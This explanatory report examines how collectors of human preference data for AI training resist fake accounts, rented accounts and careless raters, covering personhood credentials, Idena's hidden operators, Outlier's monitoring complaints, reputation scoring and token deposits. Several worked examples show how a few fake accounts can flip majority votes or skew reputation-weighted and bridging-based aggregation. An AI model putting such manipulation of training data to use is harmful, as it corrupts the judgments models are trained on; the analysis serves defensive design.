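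Colombia's regulator went further and in October 2025 ordered World to close its data processing in the country, then upheld the order on appeal on June 18, 2026, which made it final, according to Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation*. *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation* (Moss, 2026) reports that the regulator also warned that the ruling binds any foreign company that processes Colombians' data. A collector who accepted only World ID therefore could not enrol new people in Colombia.

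### Vouching and meeting in person

In some systems, members confirm that they know one another. BrightID, for example, analyses the resulting map of connections. Douceur's objection to vouching still applies, but analysing the map can limit the damage. An attacker can easily create 10,000 accounts that all vouch for one another, but connecting them to the rest of the network is harder because each link requires deceiving or paying a real person. If only five such links exist, the software can detect that the whole cluster depends on five people and ignore most of it.

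But a remote village, or a group of recent immigrants who mostly know each other, can look much the same on the map, and a collector may particularly want their views. The map is also sensitive, because it can reveal who belongs to a political or religious group.

Meetings in person can show that each contributor is one person without any of this information. The computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed "pseudonym parties", at which organisers in several towns gather people at the same hour, close the doors and give everyone one token as they leave. Nobody can collect two tokens, because nobody can be in two places at once. The organisers don't need to know anyone's name. But they could secretly give their friends extra tokens, so someone has to watch them. An outsider who wants a false identity has to pay someone to attend, and pay again each time the tokens expire.

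### Adding up weak signals

A collector can also combine several checks that would be too weak alone. Gitcoin Passport, which Ide and Sharma include in their review of such systems, was built for a programme that funds open-source software. The programme matches donations by a formula that favours projects with many donors, which gives people a reason to invent donors. Passport gives each user points for evidence such as established online accounts, and each service that uses Passport sets the minimum score its users need.

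Such a score measures how hard an identity is to fake. Suppose a phone number is worth 5 points and costs a faker $2, an old social media account is worth 5 points and costs $5, a history of cryptocurrency payments is worth 10 points and costs $20, and a passport is worth 15 points and costs $50. If the threshold is 20 points, the cheapest false identity combines the phone number, the social media account and the payment history, and costs $27. Raising the threshold to 25 increases the cost to $57. But then nobody can reach the threshold without a passport, because the other three signals add up to only 20 points.

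A score can also favour some honest people over others. In the example, someone with a passport and a phone number passes at the lower threshold, while someone with neither a passport nor any cryptocurrency can't get above 10 points. Fakers buy whichever signals are cheapest. The system must also record which phone numbers and accounts people have already used, or the same $27 would buy any number of identities.

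### How a personhood credential works

A collector that runs these checks itself ends up with a file on each contributor. Personhood credentials are meant to avoid this by having a separate organisation check the person. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) describe three parties in *Personhood credentials*. The issuer checks that someone is a real person, the holder keeps the credential on their own device, and a service, such as a collector's website, accepts it. As an issuer, a government could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number.

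Adler and Hitzig both worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded World. The paper doesn't advocate any particular system, though, and its definition doesn't require biometrics.

Under the definition, an issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential. The holder must also appear under a different pseudonym at each service, and the pseudonyms must be impossible to connect, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

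One common design meets these conditions as follows. The holder's phone generates a long random number *s*, which it never reveals. It computes

C = H(s)

and sends only *C* to the issuer. Here *H* is a hash function, which is practically impossible to reverse. Once the issuer has checked the person, it adds *C* to a public list. When the holder joins a service called *Q*, the phone computes a pseudonym

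P = H(s, Q)

and sends it to the service with a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing beyond that fact. In this case the statement is that the sender knows a secret number, that the hash of this number is somewhere on the issuer's list, and that *P* comes from the same number and the name *Q*.

The service can check the proof but can't tell which entry on the list belongs to the holder. If the holder tries to open a second account, the phone can only produce the same *P*, and the service refuses it. At another service, *R*, the pseudonym is H(s, R), which looks unrelated to *P*. The issuer knows who registered *C*, but it can't compute that person's pseudonyms because it doesn't know *s*, which is far too long to guess.

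A collector can decide how much to learn about contributors by choosing the name *Q*. If it uses one name for a whole project, each contributor keeps the same pseudonym throughout, so the collector can limit how many comparisons each person makes, test whether they answer consistently, and remove all their work if it turns out to be bad. If it uses a new name for every question, each person still gets only one vote per question, but the collector can't connect someone's answer about abortion with their answer about immigration. It also can't remove a careless person's other answers or credit anyone for a body of work.

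Payment can undo much of this protection. A collector who pays for 200 comparisons by bank transfer learns which person is behind the pseudonym. The credential also can't hide what people write or their network address.

### Where the limit of one credential fails

The limit applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that people have a choice and no single organisation controls access. But if a collector accepts credentials from three issuers, someone who qualifies with all three can open three accounts. In the earlier vote of 55 to 45, six supporters of the losing answer could each add two extra votes this way and win 57 to 55.

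Accepting credentials from only one issuer closes this gap but gives that issuer a great deal of power, because anyone it refused would be unable to contribute. Adler and colleagues list fair access and checks on issuers' power among the problems any such system has to solve, along with free expression and resistance to attack.

Losing a phone causes a similar problem. If the issuer replaces a lost credential with one based on a new random number, the holder will look like a new person to every service. The issuer can cancel the old credential, but a service that already has an account under the old pseudonym won't be able to link it to the new one.

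Adler and colleagues argue that AI can't forge these credentials because it can't pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography. This holds only if the issuer checks people offline. A credential that someone can get by sending a selfie is no harder to fake than the selfie, and Adler and colleagues urge organisations to reconsider how much they trust selfie checks.

### What users think of these checks

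Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people about personhood credentials and asked them to design their own. Many were sceptical, partly because they felt less able to judge the risks of a new technology than those of familiar checks. Their willingness to use a credential depended on what data they had to hand over and which service requested it, and their expectations were stricter for areas such as finance and health. They also cared whether the issuer was a government or a private company and whether they had to enrol in person.

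Some participants did think a credential would make survey and gaming sites fairer for legitimate users. That is encouraging for collectors of value judgments, but 23 interviews are too few to estimate how many contributors would refuse one. It also matters who refuses. If people who distrust governments avoid a government credential, the collector loses a group with distinctive political views and may never know it.

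The participants' own designs often called for more checking, including regular biometric checks, credentials that expire, and government supervision of the issuers. Regular biometric checks are supposed to ensure that only the rightful holder uses a credential. But they require scanning people's faces or fingers repeatedly, and earlier research that Ide and Sharma cite found that people worry more about privacy with biometrics than with other methods.

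### Selling, renting and lending accounts

A real person can pass any of these checks and then sell the account, rent it out, lend it to a relative or let an AI agent use it.

In a second experiment, the AlgorithmWatch reporters advertised for people to work on an Outlier account in return for 40% of its earnings. They spoke to six people in Kenya. One said he already worked on a Canadian account and that its owner gave him half the money. Another claimed to manage a team of workers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. These people had reason to exaggerate their experience, though some sent screenshots of their work.

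AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the work. Outlier didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts and closes them where necessary. An American who works for Outlier in Germany told the reporters that the company had begun banning far more people.

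The contributor's identity matters much more for a value judgment than for a maths problem. The man in Kenya may compare answers carefully and give his honest opinion, but the collector will record it as a Canadian's. A collector who gives extra weight to answers from under-represented countries could make the error worse, because the weights would depend on where the account owners live.

Repeated face checks make it harder to sell an account, because the buyer will fail the next one. They do much less to prevent renting, since the owner can come back briefly to pass each check.

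### Idena's hidden operators

The best evidence of how far renting can go comes from Idena, a blockchain that set out in 2019 to give every verified person one account, one vote and an equal reward. It verified people without names or biometrics by having everyone solve six puzzles within two minutes, at the same moment worldwide. Each puzzle showed a set of pictures in two orders, only one of which told a story. To stay verified, people had to return for a new session every one to three weeks.

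This mostly worked as a test that each participant was human and had only one account. Ohlhaver and colleagues, who studied the period from August 2019 to May 2022, report that bots failed to create accounts. Today's AI models might well find the puzzles easier. A very quick person could perhaps manage two accounts, or in rare cases three. The fixed hour was inconvenient for some people, since sessions then began at 13:30 UTC, which is 5:30 a.m. in California in winter.

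Idena also held back a fifth of each account's rewards as a deposit. A seller could withdraw the deposit straight after a sale, which would cancel the account, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

Renting spread anyway. Within the first 18 months, the project's team noticed that many accounts sent all their rewards to the same place. Some participants used altered software that hid the secret keys to their own accounts. In December 2020, a Russian operator admitted in a private message to finding more than 500 people who solved the puzzles for local currency. Another operator, in Indonesia, had over 1,400 paid accounts, and one in Egypt shared pictures of children taking part.

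The money explains why, since accounts earned a median of $14 per session for about 15 minutes' work, including preparation. That works out to $56 an hour, while Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate median wages of $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. An operator could pay people more than they would earn elsewhere and still keep most of the reward.

In March 2021 Idena began to let accounts join openly declared pools, hoping to make the hidden groups visible. Ohlhaver and colleagues later examined the 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. They found signs in all of them that the operator had the members' secret keys, such as many accounts acting at the same moment and passing their rewards to the operator. Transfers between pools showed that some had the same operator, so the 31 pools had only 23 separate operators.

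By May 2022 these 23 operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards. The three largest had about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards. These figures are minimums because they leave out smaller pools and any undeclared operators.

Payment records can't show what members knew or agreed to. Some may have understood the system and chosen to let an operator manage everything. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this unlikely for most members, because joining a pool no longer required them to give up their keys, and because a service with informed customers would have left some trace of advertising or complaints. For a collector counting opinions, it hardly matters whether members agreed, since one operator could act for hundreds of people either way. Two of the three authors hold Idena's tokens, and one of those two founded the project, so their interests would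 have favoured a milder conclusion.

Idena kept the pools from dominating its votes by counting each declared pool as a single voter. Pools with more than 15 accounts had 61% of the accounts but only 2.4% of the votes. Operators accepted this because declaring a pool meant they didn't have to run separate software for every account. Collectors of preference data can't offer that convenience, so they would have to find the pools themselves.

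### What an identity check buys

Identity checks are still useful despite Idena's history. They force someone who could otherwise open a hundred accounts alone, for almost no money, to find a hundred other people willing to take part. At the prices AlgorithmWatch saw, the 11 accounts needed to reverse a vote of 55 to 45 would cost between $275 and $770, and the 108 accounts needed to supply 3% of Meta's Community Alignment dataset would cost between $2,700 and $7,560. The accounts would earn some of that money back. These sums would not deter a company that wanted to influence a model, but a large group of accomplices is harder to keep secret.

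An AI agent can do work that would otherwise require finding another person, but it still needs a verified account. Some verified Prolific workers already submit a chatbot's answers, and an agent could do the whole job between face checks. EconoTimes reports that World has outlined possible checks for agents that act on a person's behalf. Limiting each person to one account would at least stop an agent's owner from voting more than once.

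### The complaints against Outlier

To detect rented accounts and hidden AI use, a collector has to watch people after they enrol. Under Outlier's rules, Scale's software captures the contributor's screen about once a minute on some projects, and sometimes records video. The captures can include private messages or other browser tabs. Popular AI reports that Scale normally deletes the images after seven days and the video after 90. Automated detection can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases because of a single image.

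On October 27, 2026, the Vienna privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each is on behalf of one Outlier worker. Scale has no main office in the European Union, so no single authority takes the lead, and the four countries' authorities could reach different conclusions. noyb says in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers and that its surveillance clearly violates European workers' right to data protection.

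The complaints allege that while people work, Outlier sends details such as their network addresses and the pages they visit to outside companies, including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. Researchers counted up to 19 trackers and said that some of the records would allow someone to replay a work session. The complaints also allege that workers must repeatedly send Persona their identity documents and videos of their faces, and that Scale ignored workers who asked for copies of their own data.

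Scale rejected the complaints the next day, calling the claims unfounded and inaccurate, Rijo reports. It said that Outlier tells contributors about its practices and requires their consent. It also said that verification and monitoring prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and ensure accurate pay, that contributors themselves turn on the screen recording, and that it doesn't sell their personal data. As of November 3, no regulator had found any wrongdoing.

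Scale's notice on screen monitoring complicates the company's argument about consent. It states that Scale does not rely on consent under the GDPR but on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires weighing a company's needs against people's rights. Contributors may refuse the monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on projects that require it. Popular AI notes that European guidance requires consent to be freely given, which is hard to reconcile with losing paid work for refusing.

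The three allegations also differ in how closely they relate to fraud. Repeated face checks make it harder to sell accounts, and screen captures may reveal someone pasting in a chatbot's answers, so Scale can argue that it needs them. That argument doesn't apply to advertising trackers, because telling TikTok which page a contributor is viewing doesn't help show that the contributor is one real person. Outlier's privacy policy lists marketing as a reason for sharing data with social media and advertising networks. Scale could remove those trackers and answer requests for data without making fake accounts easier to open.

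## Can reputation scores remove bad contributors without removing dissenters?

An identity check can show that an account belongs to one real person, but not whether that person reads the answers before choosing. To judge this, a collector can look at the person's past work. A reputation score sums up that record in a number, which the collector uses to decide who gets work or how much each person's judgments count.

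### Approval rates

The simplest score is the approval rate, the share of a person's past jobs that clients accepted. Survey sites let clients exclude anyone below a chosen rate. But the rate is only as reliable as the clients' checks. Researchers using Prolific approved almost all the AI-assisted work that Sehgal and colleagues found, so someone could rely on a chatbot for years and keep a nearly perfect score.

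Approval rates also favour people with long records. Suppose a collector requires a 95% approval rate. Someone with 1,000 approved jobs and no rejections can have the next 52 rejected and still keep access. A newcomer with ten approved jobs drops to 91% and loses access after a single rejection, even if the client was wrong.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

Many collectors compare raters with one another instead. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979, for cases where several doctors assess the same patient. It assumes that every question has a right answer that nobody has recorded. The method first treats the majority's answer as provisionally right and uses it to estimate each rater's accuracy. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

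In a simplified version with one accuracy figure per rater, each rater's choice multiplies the odds of that answer by *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the rater is right. This multiplier is 9 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for one who is right 60% of the time. If one 90% rater chooses A and two 60% raters choose B, the odds are 9 to 2.25 in favour of A, a probability of 80%. This weighting is sensible for facts, because one careful reader should outweigh two poor ones.

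The assumption fails for value judgments. Suppose five raters compare ten pairs of answers. They all agree on five pairs. Each of the other five pairs has a blunt answer and a gentle one, and three raters always choose the blunt answer while two always choose the gentle one. If the collector counts the majority's choice as correct, the three score 10 out of 10 and the two score 5. To avoid treating anyone as perfect, the collector adds one right and one wrong answer to each record, which gives accuracies of 11/12 and 6/12.

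The multiplier is then 11 for each of the three raters who prefer blunt answers and 1 for each of the two who prefer gentle ones. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the method now ignores those two, even on questions where everyone agreed. On the contested pairs, the odds in favour of the blunt answer are 11 × 11 × 11, or 1,331 to 1, so the method treats a three-to-two vote as nearly certain. If seven of the ten pairs had been contested, the two raters' multiplier would have been 0.5, and each vote for a gentle answer would have counted as evidence for the blunt one.

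Someone could exploit the same arithmetic with fake accounts. If they add two accounts that copy the raters who prefer gentle answers, the contested votes go four to three in favor of gentle. The method then ignores the three honest raters who prefer blunt answers and rates the gentle answers as almost certainly right.

### Spending a good score and escaping a bad one

A reputation score deters bad work only from people who expect to need the score again. A contributor can work carefully for months, then use that score to favor an employer's product in a few hundred comparisons. A collector who gives recent work more weight will notice the change sooner, but the bad judgments may already be in the training data.

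Someone with a bad score can also abandon the account and open another. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) calls this whitewashing and treats it as one of three main threats to reputation systems, along with sybil attacks and careless or dishonest feedback.

*Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) models online markets with a simple repeated game that can also be applied to rating work. Suppose a careful batch of comparisons is worth $1 to the rater after the cost of their time. A careless batch is worth $2, but the collector bans anyone who submits one. After each batch, there is an even chance that the collector will need another. A careful rater can then expect to earn $1 + $0.50 + $0.25 + ... = $2, so a rater gains nothing by being careless. But a careless rater who can open a new account for free after each ban can expect $4.

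A $2 fee for each new account would remove that advantage, but it would also take everything an honest newcomer could expect to earn. Collectors who charge no fee usually distrust newcomers instead, for example by giving them less work, which also hurts the honest ones.

The damage from whitewashing depends on how much a good record is worth. *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) describes a field experiment on eBay in which an established seller earned 8.1% more under an existing identity than under new ones. Losing that advantage would hurt an honest trader but would not deter someone who could make much more from a single fraud.

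According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Friedman and Resnick instead proposed free pseudonyms that nobody can replace. Personhood credentials can work this way, so someone who leaves a project and comes back keeps the same record.

### The Cheng-Friedman proof

Contributors can also vouch for one another's judgment, and the collector can compute scores from the network of endorsements. Google's PageRank algorithm scores web pages similarly, counting links and giving more weight to those from high-scoring pages.

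Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied whether reputation scores can withstand fake accounts. They call a scoring rule symmetric if an account's score depends only on its position in the network, and sybilproof if nobody can gain by adding fake accounts, for instance by overtaking someone who ranked higher. They proved that no symmetric rule is sybilproof, except useless rules that give everyone the same score.

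Tang outlines the proof with a network of four accounts. The attacker owns account 1, and account 4 has the highest score. The attacker makes fake copies of the other three accounts and copies all the endorsements. The fake account 4 has the same position in the network as the real one, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score. The attacker therefore controls an account that ranks level with the best, unless account 1 has caught up with them, which would also be a gain.

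Symmetric rules remain vulnerable even when an attacker can add only one fake account, as Loiseau shows in a stronger version of the theorem. The gain from one fake can be large. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) report in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* that a page can often triple or quadruple its PageRank score by exchanging links with one other page and linking to nothing else.

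### Trust from a chosen starting point

Some asymmetric rules are sybilproof. They measure trust outward from accounts the collector already knows, such as its own staff. One such rule counts the steps in the shortest chain of endorsements from the staff to each contributor. If the staff endorse Ana and Ana endorses Ben, Ana is one step away and Ben is two. Any fake accounts that only Ana endorses are also two steps away, and they can't bring Ana closer to the staff or push anyone else further away.

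Another rule, called max-flow, limits how much trust each endorsement can carry and scores an account by the total trust that can reach it. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues say in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that fake accounts can't improve anyone's rank under this rule, but Loiseau says they can. An example supports Loiseau. Suppose the staff give Ana 5 units of trust and Ben 1, and Ana's endorsement of Ben can carry up to 5. Ben scores 6 and Ana scores 5, so Ben ranks first. If Ana moves her endorsement to a fake account that nobody else endorses, Ben falls to 1 and Ana overtakes him.

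Stannat and colleagues also identify a problem that matters more for counting votes. Under max-flow, no fake account scores higher than its owner, but the fakes' scores add up. If Ana has a score of 5 and endorses 1,000 fakes, each fake can also score 5. A collector who weights votes by score would then give Ana and her fakes a combined weight of 5,005 instead of 5.

Hopcroft and Sheldon's rule limits the total score of Ana's fake accounts. An account's score is the chance that a random walk reaches it. The walk starts at a trusted account and follows endorsements at random, with a 15% chance of stopping at each step. Ana can't raise her own score by endorsing anyone, because her endorsements matter only once the walk has reached her. If every walk starts from a fixed set of trusted accounts, her fakes' scores can't add up to more than about 6.7 times her own, however many she creates. Hopcroft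 and Sheldon consider Cheng and Friedman's standard of ruling out any gain from fakes very strong, and aim to limit the harm instead.

EigenKarma, a system that volunteers built for online forums and discussion groups, calculates separate trust scores for each reader, starting from that reader's own upvotes. Upvoting someone raises the reader's score for that person a little, and for the people that person has upvoted slightly less. There is no overall score, so a million upvotes from fake accounts have no effect on a reader whose network doesn't include them. But newcomers start with no trust from anyone. Votes are also easy to expose, because someone could open a blank account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusts.

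On a forum, readers who disagree can each follow the people they trust. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol whose guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if their tastes are incompatible. The protocol is for people deciding whom to deal with, so each group can act on its own experience. But a collector training one model for everybody has to combine the groups' judgments. If it uses only its own staff as the starting point for measuring trust, contributors who think like the staff's acquaintances will probably carry more weight. It could choose starting points from several communities, but someone would still have to pick the communities.

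### Disagreement that follows a pattern

A score based on agreement would do little harm to minorities if people disagreed only by accident. To see whether they do, *PluriHarms* researchers Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). People disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper part of the range. Those with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones.

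These differences are real but small. Personal traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27%. Much of the remaining variation could come from individual convictions or from carelessness, and a score based on agreement would penalise both.

### Comparing raters with themselves

A fairer test is whether people give the same answer when they see the same question again. Someone with a rare but settled opinion passes, and someone who clicks at random usually fails. The test doesn't require a known right answer or a comparison with other people's answers.

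Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this kind of inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person scored identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave a routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot.

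Those 44 cases don't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. In a broader set of 683 nearly identical pairs, 20% had scores that differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to include different answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

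PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so researchers compared each person's ratings of requests that meant the same thing in different words. Across three such pairs, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

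### What happened when researchers removed inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of majority verdicts in PluriHarms, but their appendix suggests a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five raters at random and recorded whether most of them scored each prompt above 50. Keeping only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure probably combines both tests.

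Even the smaller figure matters, because the changes weren't random. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so this filter would mainly remove people with more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as evidence that inconsistent ratings bias the data towards permissiveness, but the filter could also be removing a legitimate opinion.

The second possibility is hard to dismiss because their measure of consistency may count careful distinctions as inconsistency. Instead of repeating questions, they measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or harm to children, compared with that person's ratings in general. Li and colleagues had written requests ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous, so someone who gives a low score to an innocent question about children and a high score to a dangerous one will vary far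 more within the theme than someone who rates any mention of children as dangerous.

Age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent under this measure, so the filter is less likely to exclude a particular demographic group. It would still exclude many permissive raters. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

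### What repeated questions cost and miss

Repeating questions word for word avoids the problem with themes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's questions, with at least 20 other questions between the original and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In a project with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% of the questions adds $250 to the $5,000 budget.

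Repeating 15 to 20 comparisons adds little work for someone who does thousands of ratings. But the median contributor to Community Alignment made only 67 comparisons, so that many repeats would add 22% to 30% to their work. Repeating 5% of their comparisons would give about three repeats, far too few to judge anyone.

Even 20 repeated comparisons leave a lot of room for error. In the small experiment described earlier, honest people chose the same answer again 68% of the time. Suppose a collector keeps everyone who gives the same answer on at least 12 of the 20. If every honest rater had that 68% rate, about 16% of them would fail, while 25% of people who click at random would pass. The collector could do better by repeating only comparisons where the rater clearly prefers one answer, since honest people answer those more consistently. But the collector would then learn less about how raters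 judge close questions.

Consistency also doesn't show that a rater is honest. A program that always picks the longer answer never contradicts itself, and neither does someone paid to favour one company's model. Westwood's survey agent kept a record of its earlier answers to avoid contradicting them. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that two raters can also each be perfectly consistent while understanding "helpful" differently. To detect that, the collector would have to ask them what they meant or analyse how different groups use the word.

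### Users who compare a stronger and a weaker model

Ordinary chatbot users choose their own questions, so a company can't easily show them repeats or gold questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two replies from different models, one of which people generally prefer. If people choose the stronger model's reply 70% of the time, a careful user should do so about 70% of the time, and someone clicking at random about 50%. Their formula is

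P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is the rate at which people in general prefer the stronger model and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. With μ at 70%, a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. Like the Dawid-Skene method, Cai and Li's algorithm switches between estimating each user's reliability and updating its picture of the whole group. The company then trains only on choices by users above some level. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the resulting models.

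This method penalizes dissenters less than scoring agreement on each question does. Users can side with the minority on any particular comparison, because their score depends only on how often they choose the stronger model overall. But a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style, perhaps because its replies are shorter, may choose the stronger model less than half the time, and the formula cannot distinguish that user from an inattentive one.

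The estimate also depends heavily on μ. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 60%, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) if μ is 100%. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen samples. With 50 samples and a true rate of 60%, the estimate of μ would typically be off by about seven percentage points. It would also reflect the experts' tastes, which ordinary users may not share.

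Their main analysis assumes that μ is the same for everyone. Where it differs, they suggest grouping similar users or accounting for the question's subject. This could protect a minority that the company has already recognised, but it needs enough data on each group. A dishonest user can also pass the test by voting normally on most comparisons and lying only about a chosen subject.

### Judgments that opponents share

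Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter), rewards a different kind of agreement. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X generally shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other both rate it helpful. The system works out who usually disagrees from their past ratings, so it doesn't need to ask about anyone's politics. In its basic published form, it predicts each rating as

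predicted rating = m + a + b + (v × w)

Here *m* is a baseline for all ratings, *a* is how generous the rater is in general, *b* is how helpful the note is in general, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *w* is the note's slant. The system chooses the values that best fit all the ratings. If only one camp likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for that support and *b* stays low. If both camps like it, *b* rises, and X publishes the note once *b* is high enough. Volunteers also build a record based on how well their ratings match the final decisions, so they gain little by siding with the larger camp and more by recognising what both camps will accept.

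A collector could apply the same idea to AI answers. Suppose one camp has 80 contributors and another has 20. Everyone in the larger camp approves of answer X and nobody in the smaller camp does, while 75% of each camp approves of answer Y. X wins a simple count by 80 approvals to 75. The formula gives the two camps roughly equal weight. With exactly equal weight, X averages 50% approval and Y averages 75%, so Y wins.

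The evidence for this approach is encouraging, but it comes from social media. Researchers at Twitter reported in 2022 that people who saw notes chosen this way were less likely to share the posts the notes were attached to. This suggests that the method finds useful notes, but it doesn't show that the method would choose better training data for a chatbot. Most proposed notes never appear because they don't win enough support from both sides. A collector who kept only judgments that both camps accept might have little data left on the most contested questions, and would lose any sincere view that only one camp holds, whatever that camp's size.

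Giving a small camp so much influence also makes the result easier to manipulate with fake accounts. In the example, someone could open 20 accounts that vote like the smaller camp on everything else but approve of X and reject Y. The smaller camp's approval of X would rise from 0% to 50%, and its approval of Y would fall from 75% to 37.5%. X would then win with an average approval of 75% to Y's 56%, even though nobody already in the smaller camp had changed their mind.

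## Do tokens and forfeitable deposits buy honest judgments?

A contributor who ruins a reputation score can open another account. Losing money is harder to ignore, so some companies require contributors to put down a deposit before they judge anything, and keep some or all of it if the work turns out to be bad. Cryptocurrency projects call putting down the deposit "staking" and taking it away "slashing". Contributors usually deposit tokens, which are tradable units of digital money that a project issues on a blockchain.

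### Why pay in tokens?

a16z crypto made the usual case for tokens in *Investing in Yupp*. The investment firm had a financial interest in the argument because it led the first funding round of Yupp, the site that paid people to compare AI answers. It said blockchains make it easier to reward contributors, give AI developers a record they can audit, and let everyone who helps improve AI share in the rewards.

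Easier payment is the most practical of these benefits. A bank transfer abroad can cost more than a single judgment is worth, while a collector can send small sums in tokens to anyone with a digital wallet. Yupp offered stablecoins, tokens designed to keep the value of a dollar, but the cryptocurrency newsletter Bankless reports that Yupp also paid through PayPal and Stripe. The public record has the same uses and limits as the signed records described earlier.

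The promised share in later value goes to whoever holds the tokens, including people who may never have judged anything. Sapien, a company that checks data for AI developers, said in May 2026 that some of its revenue would flow back towards token holders. It later began paying people up to 20% a year just for depositing its token, according to company announcements collected in CommunityOne's *Sapien Updates & Events*. At the top rate, someone who bought and deposited 2,500 tokens would earn 500 more a year without reading any answers. A contributor who sold their tokens would no longer receive a share.

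### How Sapien's deposits work

Sapien's own documents are the main source on its system, Proof of Quality. Sapien's *Proof of Quality* describes the original design, in which a contributor locks up some of the company's tokens as a deposit before taking on a complex task. Someone with a higher reputation then reviews the work. The contributor gets paid if the reviewer approves it and may lose some or all of the deposit if not. Reviewers who approve poor work can also lose money and reputation.

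At Sapien, an occasional poor task brings a warning, retraining or a temporary restriction. Contributors can lose up to 25% of their deposit for repeated problems, and the whole deposit and their account for fraud. Good work builds a reputation that Sapien describes as a portable professional credential.

In *Proof of Quality*, Sapien's chief executive, Stone (2026), argues that reputation alone is "free to build and cheap to burn". Stone also describes a newer version of the system in which several reviewers judge each item separately. Each reviewer submits a hash of their assessment and reveals the assessment only after all the hashes are in. The system checks that each assessment matches its hash, so nobody can wait to see how the others voted before deciding. Sapien reported that in a March 2026 test, each review locked part of the reviewer's deposit until the reviewers reached a consensus.

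This procedure stops reviewers from copying votes during the review, but they can still agree on an answer beforehand in a group chat. Stone concedes that it also doesn't stop one person from running a thousand reviewer accounts. To deter that, Sapien relies on the cost of the deposits and on requiring reviewers to earn skills through approved work.

### When does a deposit deter careless work?

Suppose a judgment pays a reward *r* and the contributor has deposited *s*. Reading the answers properly costs *c* in time and effort, and the collector catches careless work with probability *p*. Suppose also, for now, that the collector never penalises careful work. A careful contributor then earns *r* − *c*. A careless one saves the effort but sometimes loses the deposit and the reward, so they earn on average

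(1 − p) × r − p × s

Careless work therefore pays better when

c > p × (r + s)

Suppose each judgment earns a $0.50 reward, requires a $5 deposit and takes effort worth $0.40. If the collector catches 10% of careless work, a careless contributor can expect to lose $0.55 per judgment in forfeited rewards and deposits, which is more than the $0.40 of effort saved. A careful contributor then earns $0.10 per judgment, while a careless one loses $0.05 on average. If the collector catches only 5%, the expected forfeit falls to $0.275, and the careless contributor earns $0.225 on average, compared with $0.10 for the careful one.

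The break-even detection rate is about 7.3%. Without a deposit it would be 80%, which is why deposits appeal to a collector who can check only a small part of the work.

A collector who rarely catches cheating can compensate by requiring a larger deposit. In the example, a detection rate of 5% requires a deposit of at least $7.50, and a rate of 1% at least $39.50. *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (2026) derives a similar condition for networks that pay people to run AI models, and notes that weak checking raises the barrier for honest participants.

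Sapien's milder penalties weaken the deterrent. A 25% penalty on a $5 deposit is $1.25, so the collector would have to catch about 23% of careless work to deter it, instead of 7.3%. A fall in the token's price has the same effect. If the deposit drops in value from $5 to $2.50 while the reward stays at $0.50, careless work pays better than careful work even when the collector catches 10% of it.

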